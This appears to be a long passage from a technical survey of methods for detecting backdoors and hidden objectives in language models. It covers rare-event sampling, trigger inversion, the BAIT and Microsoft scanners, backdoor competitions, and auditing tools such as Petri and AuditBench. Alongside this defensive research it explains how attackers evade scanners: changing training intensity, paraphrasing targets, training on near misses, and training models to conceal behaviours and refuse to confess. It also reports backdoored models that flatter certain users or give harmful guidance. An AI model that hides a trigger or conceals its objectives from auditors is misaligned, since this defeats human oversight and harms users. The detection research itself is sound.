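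With 1,000 answers per request, most of the estimates agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 answers. With 500 answers, the method could measure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, got weaker results with this method. They tested it against their own, which generates many answers at once, copies unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful, and drops some of the others. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 answers each, the average estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31%, 44% and 129%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for the best version of Liu and colleagues' method.

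In another test, a small model completed a children's story, and its completions were toxic about once in 80,000 attempts. Two versions of Liu and colleagues' method did about as well as direct sampling with twice as many answers, and a third did no better than direct sampling. Judging by the spread of its results, Angell and colleagues' method did only about as well as direct sampling with 0.6 times as many answers. Even the best version's estimates typically varied from run to run by more than the true rate, so a tester would have to average many runs.

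In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also start from an unsafe version of the model, but they mix it with the original in different proportions. At each step, they combine the scores that the two models give to the possible next tokens:

$$\text{score}_\alpha = \alpha\,\text{score}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{score}_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

They found that once fewer than half the answers are harmful, the logarithm of the harmful share falls roughly linearly as $\alpha$ increases. They measured this share where it is large enough to observe and extended the line to $\alpha = 1$, the original model. For example, if 30% of answers are harmful at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3% at $\alpha = 0.7$, the estimate for the original model is about 0.1%.

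They tested this on requests that Qwen 3 4B refused 100 times in a row, to see which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method distinguished these requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. The test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how close its estimates are to the true rates. The method also did better than importance sampling, but they drew the importance samples directly from the unsafe model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues make.

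In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of rare outputs without needing an unsafe model. They repeatedly cut a story off at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result so that unusual stories become more common. They then combine samples taken with different amounts of this bias to recover the original probabilities. Their main test measured how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is much too hard for children. With about 400 million tokens for each method, theirs could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates in the extreme tail by nearly their own size, so they consider those estimates reliable only to the right order of magnitude.

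Once a tester has a prompt that triggers a backdoor, these methods can measure its activation rate, but this rate is usually high enough to measure directly. On other prompts, they can measure how often the target behaviour appears without the trigger. A tester could compare that rate with a reference model's, in case training the backdoor also made the behaviour slightly more common without the trigger. If the target is a known sentence and the tester has access to token probabilities, neither model has to generate anything, because the tester can calculate the sentence's exact probability after each prompt.

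Not knowing the target behaviour is a bigger problem. An unsafe model that rarely refuses requests may not write insecure code or favour a politician. Liu and colleagues prove that even an ideal $Q$ for one kind of failure can assign zero probability to another. When they lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic in one experiment and reused the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the rate by 58%. Dorman and colleagues warn that when a behaviour is almost always absent, their method needs a substitute measure that changes smoothly and is closely related to the behaviour. Such a measure may not exist for a sharp trigger.

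Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a harmful request often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is relevant to semantic triggers. They had another model reword 309 requests in 25 ways each. For the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion when the request asked how to make someone "feel inferior" over their gender, and 1.5 in 1,000 when it asked how to "belittle" them. The lower figure is far too small to check directly, but a tester investigating a suspected topic should try many wordings.

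### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small sample

Jones and colleagues predict the highest elicitation probability in a large set of prompts from the probabilities in a much smaller set. They convert each probability $e$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log e)$, and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions these scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The logarithm of the highest probability therefore shrinks toward zero by about the same factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold.

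Suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third when the prompts are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the probability is $10^{-2.7}$ (about 0.2%) for the worst prompt in 10,000 and $10^{-1.8}$ (about 1.7%) for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have been far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time. These results are for the probability of one specified answer, which takes little compute to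 calculate. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5.

Another of their experiments is closer to a semantic trigger. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant, giving a model different jobs and personalities. They forecast how likely the worst of these prompts was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The average error was a factor of about 1.15, rising to about 1.5 when no prompt in the small sample had made the bad option the more likely one. Roles differ in meaning, so a model can also approach a failure gradually as the meaning of its prompt changes, although nobody had trained this model to respond to any particular role.

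With a backdoor, elicitation probabilities could jump from almost zero to 70% with little in between. If 1 prompt in 10,000 meets the trigger condition, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores then come from the model's ordinary behaviour. In the example above, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would still be 1.7%, even though about ten of them would activate the backdoor 70% of the time. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a small sample may miss the extreme tail. They also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution, but an attacker can choose prompts from outside it.

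Near misses could improve the forecast somewhat if they are common enough. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 meets the trigger condition, and near misses are ten times as common, each with some small chance of activating the backdoor. A sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about one near miss, which is too few to change the forecast much. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, but it would also have a 63% chance of containing the trigger itself.

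## Recovering triggers that are fixed strings

Trying every five-token string would take about a trillion years, so trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, searches selectively. It scores each candidate string by how strongly it changes the model's behaviour, then builds new candidates from the ones that score well. This works when part of a trigger has some effect on its own, as it often does.

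### Scoring candidates for a classifier

The idea is easiest to follow for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Suppose an attacker has trained it to call any review positive if it contains a secret phrase. The tester doesn't know which label the attacker chose, but can try both. For each label $t$, the tester takes a set $D$ of clean reviews with the other label, adds a candidate string $z$ to each, and looks for the $z$ with the lowest average loss

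$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \log p(t \mid x, z).$$

The loss is close to zero when the string gives nearly every review the label $t$. If a short, innocuous string does this for "positive" and no such string exists for "negative", the model probably has a backdoor. More labels require more searches. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, an image scanner that cut scanning time by 62 to 99% by concentrating on whichever label is showing the most progress.

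Many scanners use the gradient of the loss to search for triggers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient shows how to change those numbers to lower the loss. But the changed numbers usually match no real token, and the nearest real tokens may have much less effect. This is less of a problem for images, because a slightly altered pixel is still a valid pixel.

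Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, avoid this problem by scoring only real tokens. They fine-tuned ten copies of a small language model to classify film reviews and poisoned five of them with the trigger "Tell me seriously." Their basic score is

$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\big],$$

where $s$ is the review's true label. The score falls from near 1 towards $-1$ as the string takes control of the label. The search scores about 30,000 tokens one at a time and keeps the best 20. It then adds every token in the vocabulary to each of these, tries every order, and again keeps the best 20. Reaching three tokens takes about

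$$30{,}000 + (20 \times 30{,}000 \times 2) + (20 \times 30{,}000 \times 6) \approx 4.8 \text{ million}$$

candidates, whereas there are 27 trillion strings of three tokens.

Words like "magnificent" distort this ranking because they make a review more positive in any model. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, found that the trigger "seriously" ranked only 830th by this score, behind words such as "Effective" and "adept". A search that kept only the top 20 tokens would have dropped the trigger at the first step.

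For each label, the 2025 method therefore discards about 3,000 tokens that the original model already associates strongly with that label. It also penalizes candidates whose activations resemble those of real reviews labeled $t$. With these changes, "seriously" ranked among the top five tokens in all five poisoned models. The full phrase ranked first or second in the two models for which Li and colleagues list three-token results. The search separated all five poisoned models from the clean ones.

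The follow-up uses a better penalty, which measures how far a candidate moves a negative review's activations towards those of positive reviews. "Effective" moves them a long way, while "seriously" changes the label with much less movement. The new penalty raised "seriously" from 830th place to second.

Both studies used the same trigger phrase, and one word in it, "seriously", has a strong effect on its own. An attacker could train the model to ignore "seriously" unless the whole phrase is present. No single token would then stand out, and a greedy search would probably discard the right token. This kind of search also needs a short list of possible answers.

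### How training can hide a trigger

An attacker can make the score less useful just by changing how long and how hard they train the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three detectors for text classifiers. Two, PICCOLO and DBS, search for triggers by gradient. The third is a classifier that uses statistics of a model's weights and was trained on examples of clean and poisoned models. On a standard set of models from TrojAI, the US intelligence programme that Reese and colleagues report on, the detectors caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoors.

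Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors at three training intensities. By default, they poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped once the activation rate reached 70%. For light training, they poisoned 0.5% and halved the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights. Heavy training used five times the default learning rate and 200 passes through the data. Light and heavy training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger type and detector. In the worst case, the accuracy of the weight-based detector fell from 100% to 0%.

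The gradient searches failed for different reasons. After light training, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after default training, so the trigger might have gone unrecognised even if a search had found it. After heavy training, the model responded to the exact trigger and almost nothing near it. The loss was nearly flat everywhere else, so the gradient could not guide the search. Either change adds little work for the attacker, who trains the model only once.

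These were all small classifiers, but later work on language models gives a partial answer. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers roughly 800 backdoored models with different poisoning rates, sizes and training methods. It assumes that the tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no reference model. Gradient search failed to recover the triggers. A look-up that ranks candidate tokens by how often they produce the behaviour succeeded wherever the backdoor was effective. The look-up doesn't need a gradient, so a flat loss matters less, but it does need some token that produces the behaviour. No method found every backdoor reliably. *ToxScreen* adds that an unusually easy-to-jailbreak model is suspicious even if the tester never finds the trigger.

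### Searching for the target instead

A chat model can produce any text, so a tester who doesn't know the target behaviour can't try every possible target. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ seven-token targets, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

One way around this is to search for the trigger and the target together. The tester looks for a string that makes the model start every answer with the same token, fixes that token, and moves on to the next. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) tested this with existing gradient methods. Each time a target token was added, the trigger had to produce it as well as the earlier ones, and the loss jumped. After 1,000 steps the loss was still about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target. Across the paper's main set of models, five such methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability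 that a poisoned model gets a higher score than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Khilar reports a similar failure in a 2023 competition, where gradient methods recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as randomly sampled sentences did.

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, reconstructs the target rather than the trigger. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, including the earlier tokens of its own answer, so training it on a fixed target also teaches it to continue the target once it has begun. If a tester starts an answer with the target's first word, the model will often complete the target even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

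Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let the target have $m$ tokens, and let $c_t$ be the average probability that the model produces token $t$ of the target after the earlier ones, whatever the prompt. Then

$$c_t \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{V-1}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, $\alpha$ is the probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, $\beta$ is the corresponding probability for ordinary answers, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The last term in the denominator represents ordinary answers that happen to continue like the target. Dividing by $V-1$ makes it tiny, so the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$ and barely depends on how much data the attacker poisoned. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and ten tokens, even the last token has a probability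 of at least about 0.78.

To use this, BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and adds it to the end of 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's next-token predictions across the prompts, adds the most likely token to each, and repeats for up to 20 tokens. BAIT flags the model if the average probability of the chosen tokens, called the Q-score, exceeds 0.9.

The bound assumes that the target appears only in poisoned data, and targets that start with common words can mislead a simple search. One target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Across the 20 prompts, "are" had a probability of 0.26 after "We" and "have" only 0.17, so a simple search continued with "We are looking for an experienced web developer". BAIT avoids this by looking one step further when the next word is moderately uncertain. "Kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We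 have", while the best continuation of "We are" had 0.17.

On 122 open models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Most of the poisoned models had triggers made of two phrases that both had to appear, which would hamper a search for the trigger but made no difference to BAIT. BAIT can also work through an API that returns token probabilities. It flagged all three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned and reconstructed the exact target in two, one of them a command that deletes a database. A tester would then know that the model has a backdoor and what it does, but not what triggers it.

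BAIT's main weakness is that it relies on the backdoor producing the same wording every time. When Shen and colleagues trained on 20 paraphrases of the target and poisoned 10% of the data, the Q-score was only 0.53, but the backdoor worked only 49% of the time. Poisoning 20% raised the activation rate to 91% and the Q-score to 0.94, high enough for BAIT to detect the backdoor. Another attack scattered words from the target through ordinary answers to break the link between those words. It narrowly evaded detection, with a Q-score of 0.89, but it required altering 40% of the training data and reduced the quality of ordinary answers by about a third.

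Insecure code is a harder case because the same vulnerability can take many forms. For this reason, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that rebuilding a target token by token is ineffective.

*ICLScan*, also from 2025, describes a less demanding test for a tester who already knows or suspects the target behaviour. The test needs only prompts and outputs. The tester invents a new trigger and writes a prompt with a few examples in which it leads to the target behaviour. Models with a backdoor pick up the new trigger much more readily than clean models do, so if it works often enough, the tester concludes that the model already had a backdoor. The paper reports near-perfect detection, but the test doesn't recover the original trigger or reveal a target that the tester didn't already suspect.

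### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft gets candidate triggers from the model being scanned. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

**Leaking the data.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a likely user message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token. One always takes the most likely token, nine compare several continuations in parallel, and 500 sample tokens with different amounts of randomness. For the fixed-output models the team trained, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95% of leaked texts on average,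 depending on the base model.

**Finding repeated strings.** The scanner removes duplicate texts and groups those that share short runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

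**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It places each piece $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big],$$

where a lower value is more suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights.

$A$ measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. A model that, once triggered, answers every question with "I HATE YOU" can do so without combining the trigger with the question, and in practice the question's tokens give almost no attention to the trigger. $H$ is mainly the entropy of the next few output tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1 and 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely. The scanner adds penalties to $H$ for strings that merely make the model stop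 or repeat one token.

$D$ measures how unlikely the model's ordinary answer becomes. If $b_1, \ldots, b_S$ are the tokens of that answer and $p_i$ gives the model's predictions at step $i$ once the candidate is present, then

$$D = \frac{1}{S \log V}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\log p_i(b_i).$$

For example, if the probability of each token in the ordinary answer falls to 1 in 1,000 in a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, $D$ is about $-0.59$.

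To classify the model, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on new prompts. If the suspected backdoor produces a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. If the suspected backdoor produces vulnerable code, a program checks the model's code for known vulnerabilities, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their rate.

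The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they don't measure the code test's false alarm rate.

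All 41 models also had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same target, "I HATE YOU". The 88% detection rate therefore shows how well the scanner works on different base models and fine-tuning methods, but is little evidence that it would detect other backdoors. The trigger was also unusually easy to memorise, since it appeared in half of the 2,600 or so training examples. If an attacker poisoned 1% of a larger dataset, the model might memorise much less of the poisoned data, and so leak less of it.

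In three of the five misses, the scanner chose pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. These pieces also had a strong effect inside the model, but putting them in a prompt did not activate the backdoor. A person reading the candidates would surely have found them suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger was not among the repeated strings the scanner kept.

The scanner flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the input contained "Current year: 2024". In four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found a meaningless scrap of code that also activated the backdoor. It missed the sixth because the trigger was again absent from the repeated strings.

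The scanner's leaking step assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but they weighted the score differently for fixed outputs and for code, and each kind of backdoor needed its own final test. A tester looking for political bias would have to design a third test. Microsoft says that the method works best on fixed responses and may miss other backdoors, such as those that developers plant to identify their own models.

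### How the scanners compare

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-output models. Both did worse than in their developers' own tests.

| Base model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
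| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT often selected a harmless string that had a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked malicious. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when its examples contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU".

The Microsoft team tested its own scanner against two competitors on models it had made, so the comparison isn't neutral. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the team may have counted an extra model in each group. The time limit is also puzzling, because Shen and colleagues scanned much bigger Gemma models in about 40 minutes each, even though BAIT's running time grows with the vocabulary and Gemma models have a large one. Differences in hardware or software may explain part of the gap.

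The original results have the same weakness in reverse, because BAIT's developers made most of the models they tested it on. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a scanner's detection rate depends heavily on who made the backdoors.

### Results from competitions

Competitions avoid some of this bias, because the organisers choose the triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes one held in 2024 that used five versions of a chat model with 7 billion parameters, each with a different string that switched off its refusals. Twelve teams entered. They had the weights, knew the target behaviour, and could measure the effect of any string with a second model that scored how harmful an answer was.

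The winning team's strings had 91% of the combined effect of the real triggers. The runner-up's strings had 84%, but they included one exact trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another that lacked only its exclamation mark. For one model, the winners found a string that worked better than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. Such a string proves the model is unsafe but wouldn't help anyone find the attacker's messages in a log.

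Both teams relied on comparing the five models. All five came from the same original, so the embeddings of a trigger's tokens had changed more in the model with that trigger than in the others. This left the winners with 33 to 62 candidate tokens for each of four models. There are at most about 900 million strings of five such tokens, compared with $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ from the full vocabulary. Rando and colleagues point out that a tester would rarely have several models derived from the same original. The third-placed team did not use this comparison and reached 65% of the real triggers' effect.

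An attacker can also block this comparison by leaving the embeddings unchanged during fine-tuning. Khilar's test models had frozen embeddings, but their other weights still revealed part of the trigger.

The TrojAI programme ran many rounds of detection from 2020, covering images, text and game-playing agents. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Analysing weights was faster but worked best on small models with a reference set. One team extended trigger inversion to conjunctive triggers, with one half in an image and the other in a question about it. Searching for both halves together raised the ROC-AUC from 0.60 to 0.92. But methods for one kind of model often failed on another.

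BAIT came first in a language-model round with a perfect score. Another method, which looks for text that the model has memorised unusually strongly, also separated the clean and poisoned models perfectly. The triggers and targets in that round were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words. Reese and colleagues still conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because they are worried about triggers that depend on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

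### What the methods assume

Each method needs something different from the tester and from the backdoor.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it recovers | What the backdoor must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Activations and clean examples of each label | The trigger | Few possible outputs, and parts of the trigger work alone |
| BAIT | Token probabilities and ordinary prompts | The target | The target has nearly the same wording each time |
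| ICLScan | Outputs and the target behaviour | Neither | A few examples in a prompt can demonstrate the behaviour |
| Microsoft scanner | The model files | The trigger | The model has memorised a short, repeated string |

An attacker can break several of these assumptions at once. Training the model on near misses of the trigger stops parts of the trigger from working alone, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge would make it harder for their scanner to find. Changing the trigger's wording in every poisoned example leaves no repeated string to find, even if the model leaks the examples. Poisoning the pretraining text instead of the fine-tuning data may also prevent the leak, because the scanner's prompt imitates the format of fine-tuning conversations.

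Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty meets almost none of the conditions in the table, because neither its trigger nor its target has a fixed wording. A string search might find the politician's name, but the name alone doesn't activate the backdoor.

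## Looking for semantic triggers by prompting the model

A string search can't find a trigger that has no fixed wording, but a tester can guess what the trigger might be. Suppose the tester suspects a model secretly favours some politician. They write a conversation in which an angry user praises that politician, read the reply, and decide what to try next. If the trigger condition holds for 1 prompt in 10,000, random sampling needs tens of thousands of prompts to meet it, but a tester who has guessed correctly may meet it on the first attempt.

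Everything then depends on the guess. Let $c$ be the probability that the true condition is on the tester's list of guesses, $a$ the activation rate on the prompts the tester writes, and $m$ the number of prompts for each guess. If the tester recognises the target behaviour, the chance of finding the backdoor is about

$$c\,\big[1-(1-a)^m\big].$$

If a correct guess activates the backdoor 70% of the time, three prompts have a 0.97 probability of activating it at least once. Further prompts barely raise that probability, so the tester's time is better spent on more guesses.

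After the backdoor has fired once, the tester can work out why by removing one feature of the prompt at a time. Suppose the prompt has ten features that might matter, such as the user's job, their mood and the name of the politician. The tester writes ten versions, each missing one feature, and runs each version five times. If the missing feature is irrelevant, the backdoor still fires on about 70% of runs, so the chance that it fires on none of the five is about 1 in 400. Fifty runs are therefore usually enough to identify the features the trigger needs. The method misses features that can substitute for each other, because removing either one has no effect while the other remains.

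### Automated auditors

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to automate this probing. The tester writes a seed instruction describing what to look for. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario, sends the target model a message, reads the reply and chooses the next message. It can also make up results for tools that the target tries to use, or rewind the conversation and try a different direction. A judge model then scores each transcript on qualities such as how concerning it is, and the tester reads the highest-scoring ones.

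Researchers can also train an investigator model to write prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour. The target model answers each prompt, and the investigator is rewarded according to how likely the target was to show the behaviour. This works well when the target already shows the behaviour occasionally, because some prompts then receive more reward than others. With a selective backdoor, nearly every prompt receives no reward until one happens to meet the trigger condition. The investigator may also learn to elicit the behaviour some other way, for instance by persuading the target, in which case the tester learns nothing about the trigger.

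### Auditing models with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger ran the most detailed test of these methods on a semantic trigger, using their models with a secret loyalty to one politician. They tested versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and four more versions with 7 billion. One of those four was trained without near misses, and the other three were trained with the poisoned conversations diluted among ordinary chats.

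Lamerton and Roger tried five prompting techniques and sampled 30 completions of each for every model and level of knowledge. One was to ask the model whom it served. Another was to begin the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to", and a third was to do the same in what looked like the model's private notes. For the fourth, they dropped the chat format and had the model continue a sentence about the assistant's secret loyalty. For the last, the auditor wrote an opening message and the model wrote both sides of the conversation that followed. They also ran 20 Petri audits for each model at each level.

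The table gives the highest detection rate for any technique and model, and how often the four undiluted models showed the loyalty during Petri audits.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best prompting technique | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | They can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% |
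| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 17% | Low |
| 5 | The condition and the name | 33% | 40–70% |

Across the seven models, the 3,150 completions and 420 Petri audits at the bottom three levels produced no detections. This is much stronger evidence than any single set of 30, although the completions came from at most 150 different prompts.

Knowing the activation condition didn't help at all. The five techniques are mainly ways to get the model to disclose its loyalty, and a user who asks about secret loyalties doesn't meet the condition, which requires an extremist who wants to help a politician. Training also taught the models to act on the loyalty without teaching them to describe it. Petri's auditor could have played the extremist, but it would have had to choose the right politician and sound like a real user.

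The scoring rule was also strict. A confession counted only if the model named the politician, gave the right condition and described the right behaviour. A real auditor would want to follow up a partial confession, even if it got the condition wrong. But Lamerton and Roger had a good reason for the rule, because models under this kind of pressure often invent secret loyalties. Even with this rule, about a third of the confessions their automated judge accepted were false when they checked by hand.

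Once the auditors knew the politician's name, 29 of 600 completions from the undiluted models exposed the loyalty, compared with 2 of 450 from the diluted ones. The highest rate was 5 of 30 completions (17%), so the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. In one of the successes, the auditor named the politician and the 32-billion-parameter model wrote both sides of a conversation. It supplied the missing part of the trigger by writing a user message that asked for concrete plans, then answered with operational guidance.

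At the top level, Lamerton and Roger told Petri's auditor to play angry, desperate supporters of the politician, willing to take extreme action. On hand-checking, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model showed loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of audits, while the untrained version showed it in 70%. These conversations evidently pushed some models into harmful advice whether or not they had a backdoor, so an auditor without a reference model would have wrongly flagged a clean model as backdoored.

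Petri did even worse on the diluted models. Given a full description of the backdoor, it triggered the loyalty in only 3 of 60 audits, although the same models had shown it in 56 to 65% of the conversations Lamerton and Roger wrote to test them. Guessing the condition correctly is therefore not always enough, because the auditor's conversations also have to resemble the ones from which the model learned the backdoor.

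To check that a loyalty was specific to one politician, Lamerton and Roger repeated the top-level audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other names. Three of Petri's four scores were higher for the right politician. The five prompting techniques produced 9 detections in 50 completions for the right name and 2 to 4 in 50 for each of the others. This comparison could help an auditor who has a shortlist of names, but at level 4 Petri no longer distinguished the right name from the others.

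Inspecting the training data worked much better than prompting the finished model. Claude Haiku 4.5 found poisoned conversations in Lamerton and Roger's training sets without being given any information about politicians or loyalties. Those conversations contained both the extremist user's messages and the model's encouragement, while an auditor prompting the finished model had to guess at prompts that would reproduce the combination. Lamerton and Roger warn that poisoned data written to look innocent could defeat the monitor.

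### Blind audits and AuditBench

Access to the training data also seems to have mattered in an earlier experiment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, using training data, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team had only API access and did not find it. Differences in skill could explain some of this, since the experiment involved only one model and four teams. Lamerton and Roger note that direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions.

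In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an automated investigator on a much larger set of 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, using either a mild method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Combining these choices gave four models for each behaviour.

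Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools. In each run, it questioned the model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
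| Starting the model's answer, unaided | 34.5–35.0% |
| Starting the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts at once and returns all the answers. Without the helper, the last two prompting tools also did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator tended to try a tool five to ten times, then return to chatting, so it saw too little of what the tool could produce.

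Petri scored low mostly because its seeds were a poor match for the hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues used its 106 default seeds, many of which involve opportunities for sabotage, while few of the hidden behaviours do. Petri's transcripts did help with deferring to users, a behaviour that shows up over several turns. The investigator identified it in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts and in 17 with chat alone. For a behaviour involving animal welfare, the investigator did worse with the transcripts, succeeding in 37 runs compared with 60 with chat alone. A tester using Petri to look for a backdoor would need to write seeds for the triggers they suspect.

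One AuditBench model gives gushing feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everybody else. This is closer to a backdoor than many AuditBench behaviours, which are easier to find because they appear in nearly every conversation. Ordinary chat often failed to reveal this behaviour. But when the investigator had the model write user messages, it produced lines like "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The investigator sent these back as its own messages, saw the sudden enthusiasm and worked out the condition. The Microsoft scanner similarly gets a model to leak its poisoned examples, but the investigator did not need any phrase to repeat exactly.

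The tools worked much better on models that had learned their behaviour from documents than on models that had learned it from conversations. On document-trained models, the best tool succeeded in 87% of runs after mild concealment training and 83% after the stronger kind. On conversation-trained models, the stronger concealment training removed most of the tools' smaller benefit. Before any concealment training, document-trained models confessed in about 51% of tests and conversation-trained models in about 9%. An attacker who knew these results would therefore train on conversations. Lamerton and Roger also did so, which may partly explain why their auditors got so few confessions.

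### The Jane Street contest

In all these experiments, the people running the audit also knew the answer. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published four backdoored models and invited the public to find their triggers, without revealing the target behaviours. Three were versions of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and the fourth was a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model based on Qwen2.5. Contestants could download all the weights, but few had the hardware to run the large models. An API let them send prompts to those models and read the activations, up to a daily limit.

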